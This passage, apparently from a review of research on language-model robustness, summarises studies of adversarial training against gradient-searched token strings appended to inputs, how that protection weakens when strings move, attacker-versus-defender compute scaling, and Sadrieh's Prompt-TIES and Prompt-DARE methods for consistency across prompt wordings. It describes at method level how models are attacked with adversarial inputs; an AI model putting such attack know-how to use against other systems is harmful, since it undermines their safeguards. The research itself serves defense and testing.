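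Adversarial training had a much larger effect. In each round, Howe and colleagues used the current model's gradients to attack 200 texts, added the altered texts to a growing collection, and trained the model on a mixture of attacked and unaltered texts. Five rounds reduced the search's success rate from over 90% to under 20% on several tasks, and further rounds brought it below 5%. Accuracy on unaltered texts usually stayed the same or improved. These results are much better than HotFlip's, probably because the training used the same strong search as the test and always added ten tokens at the end of the text.

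The protection weakened when the adversarial strings were inserted at a different place in the text. Larger models stayed mostly robust to strings inserted 90% of the way through, while smaller ones improved more slowly or stopped improving. No model was reliably robust to strings at the beginning. The training evidently taught the models to resist a particular kind of input more than it made them less sensitive in general.

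Larger models needed fewer adversarial examples but more computation to reach the same robustness. At any given model size, the searcher had the advantage, because when the computation spent on adversarial training doubled, the searcher could keep a success rate of 2% by less than doubling its own. This advantage shrank as the models grew, and Howe and colleagues suggest that it could eventually reverse. For that to happen, the trend would have to continue well beyond the largest models they trained this way, which had about 12 billion parameters.

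### Training against changes of wording

Adversarial training prepares a model for the worst input a search can find. To make a model less sensitive to ordinary rewording, researchers usually train it on several wordings of each task. Sadrieh studied why this helps less than expected. In a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, 57% of the weights had gradients with opposite signs for at least two wordings of the same example, so averaging the gradients cancelled about a fifth of their total size.

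Sadrieh's remedy, Prompt-TIES, discards the smallest 20% of the gradient entries, picks the majority sign for each weight, and averages only the entries with that sign. If three wordings produce gradients of 0.6, 0.5 and −0.8 for a weight, the ordinary average is 0.1, while Prompt-TIES uses 0.55. A related method, Prompt-DARE, discards entries at random instead.

Sadrieh trained four models on 48 datasets and tested them on 11 others with new tasks and wordings. On the two small models, with 0.6 and 1 billion parameters, both methods roughly halved the variance of a single example's score across wordings, to about 0.06 at best. If answers are scored as right or wrong, a variance of 0.06 means that about one wording in 15 gives a different result from the rest. The 0.6-billion-parameter model also became more accurate than with any other method, but the 1-billion-parameter model lost some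 accuracy. The advantage disappeared on the two models with 8 billion parameters, in which Sadrieh had trained only small added matrices. Sadrieh suggests that the gradients of these matrices cannot be combined weight by weight in this way.

Shuffling all the wordings into the training data gave the highest accuracy on three of the four models, though it did little to reduce the variance. Another method penalized the model when its output probabilities differed between wordings. On the Llama models, this made the probabilities more similar for familiar tasks and wordings, but not for new ones. As with adversarial strings, the models became robust mainly to variation they had seen in training.

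Greater consistency also doesn't always mean more correct answers. Sadrieh examined six examples on which the 1-billion-parameter model had been especially inconsistent. After training with Prompt-TIES, the model gave the same answer to every wording of four of them, but one of those four answers was wrong.

After training on several wordings, the gap between the best and worst wordings was still 34% to 57% of average performance, depending on the model. Some of this gap may reflect the scoring, which measured how closely the generated text matched a reference answer. The gap was smaller when the models only had to rank a given set of answers. A single training run on several wordings took six to ten hours, using four high-end graphics processors at once for the larger models, and the whole project took about 3,000 processor hours.
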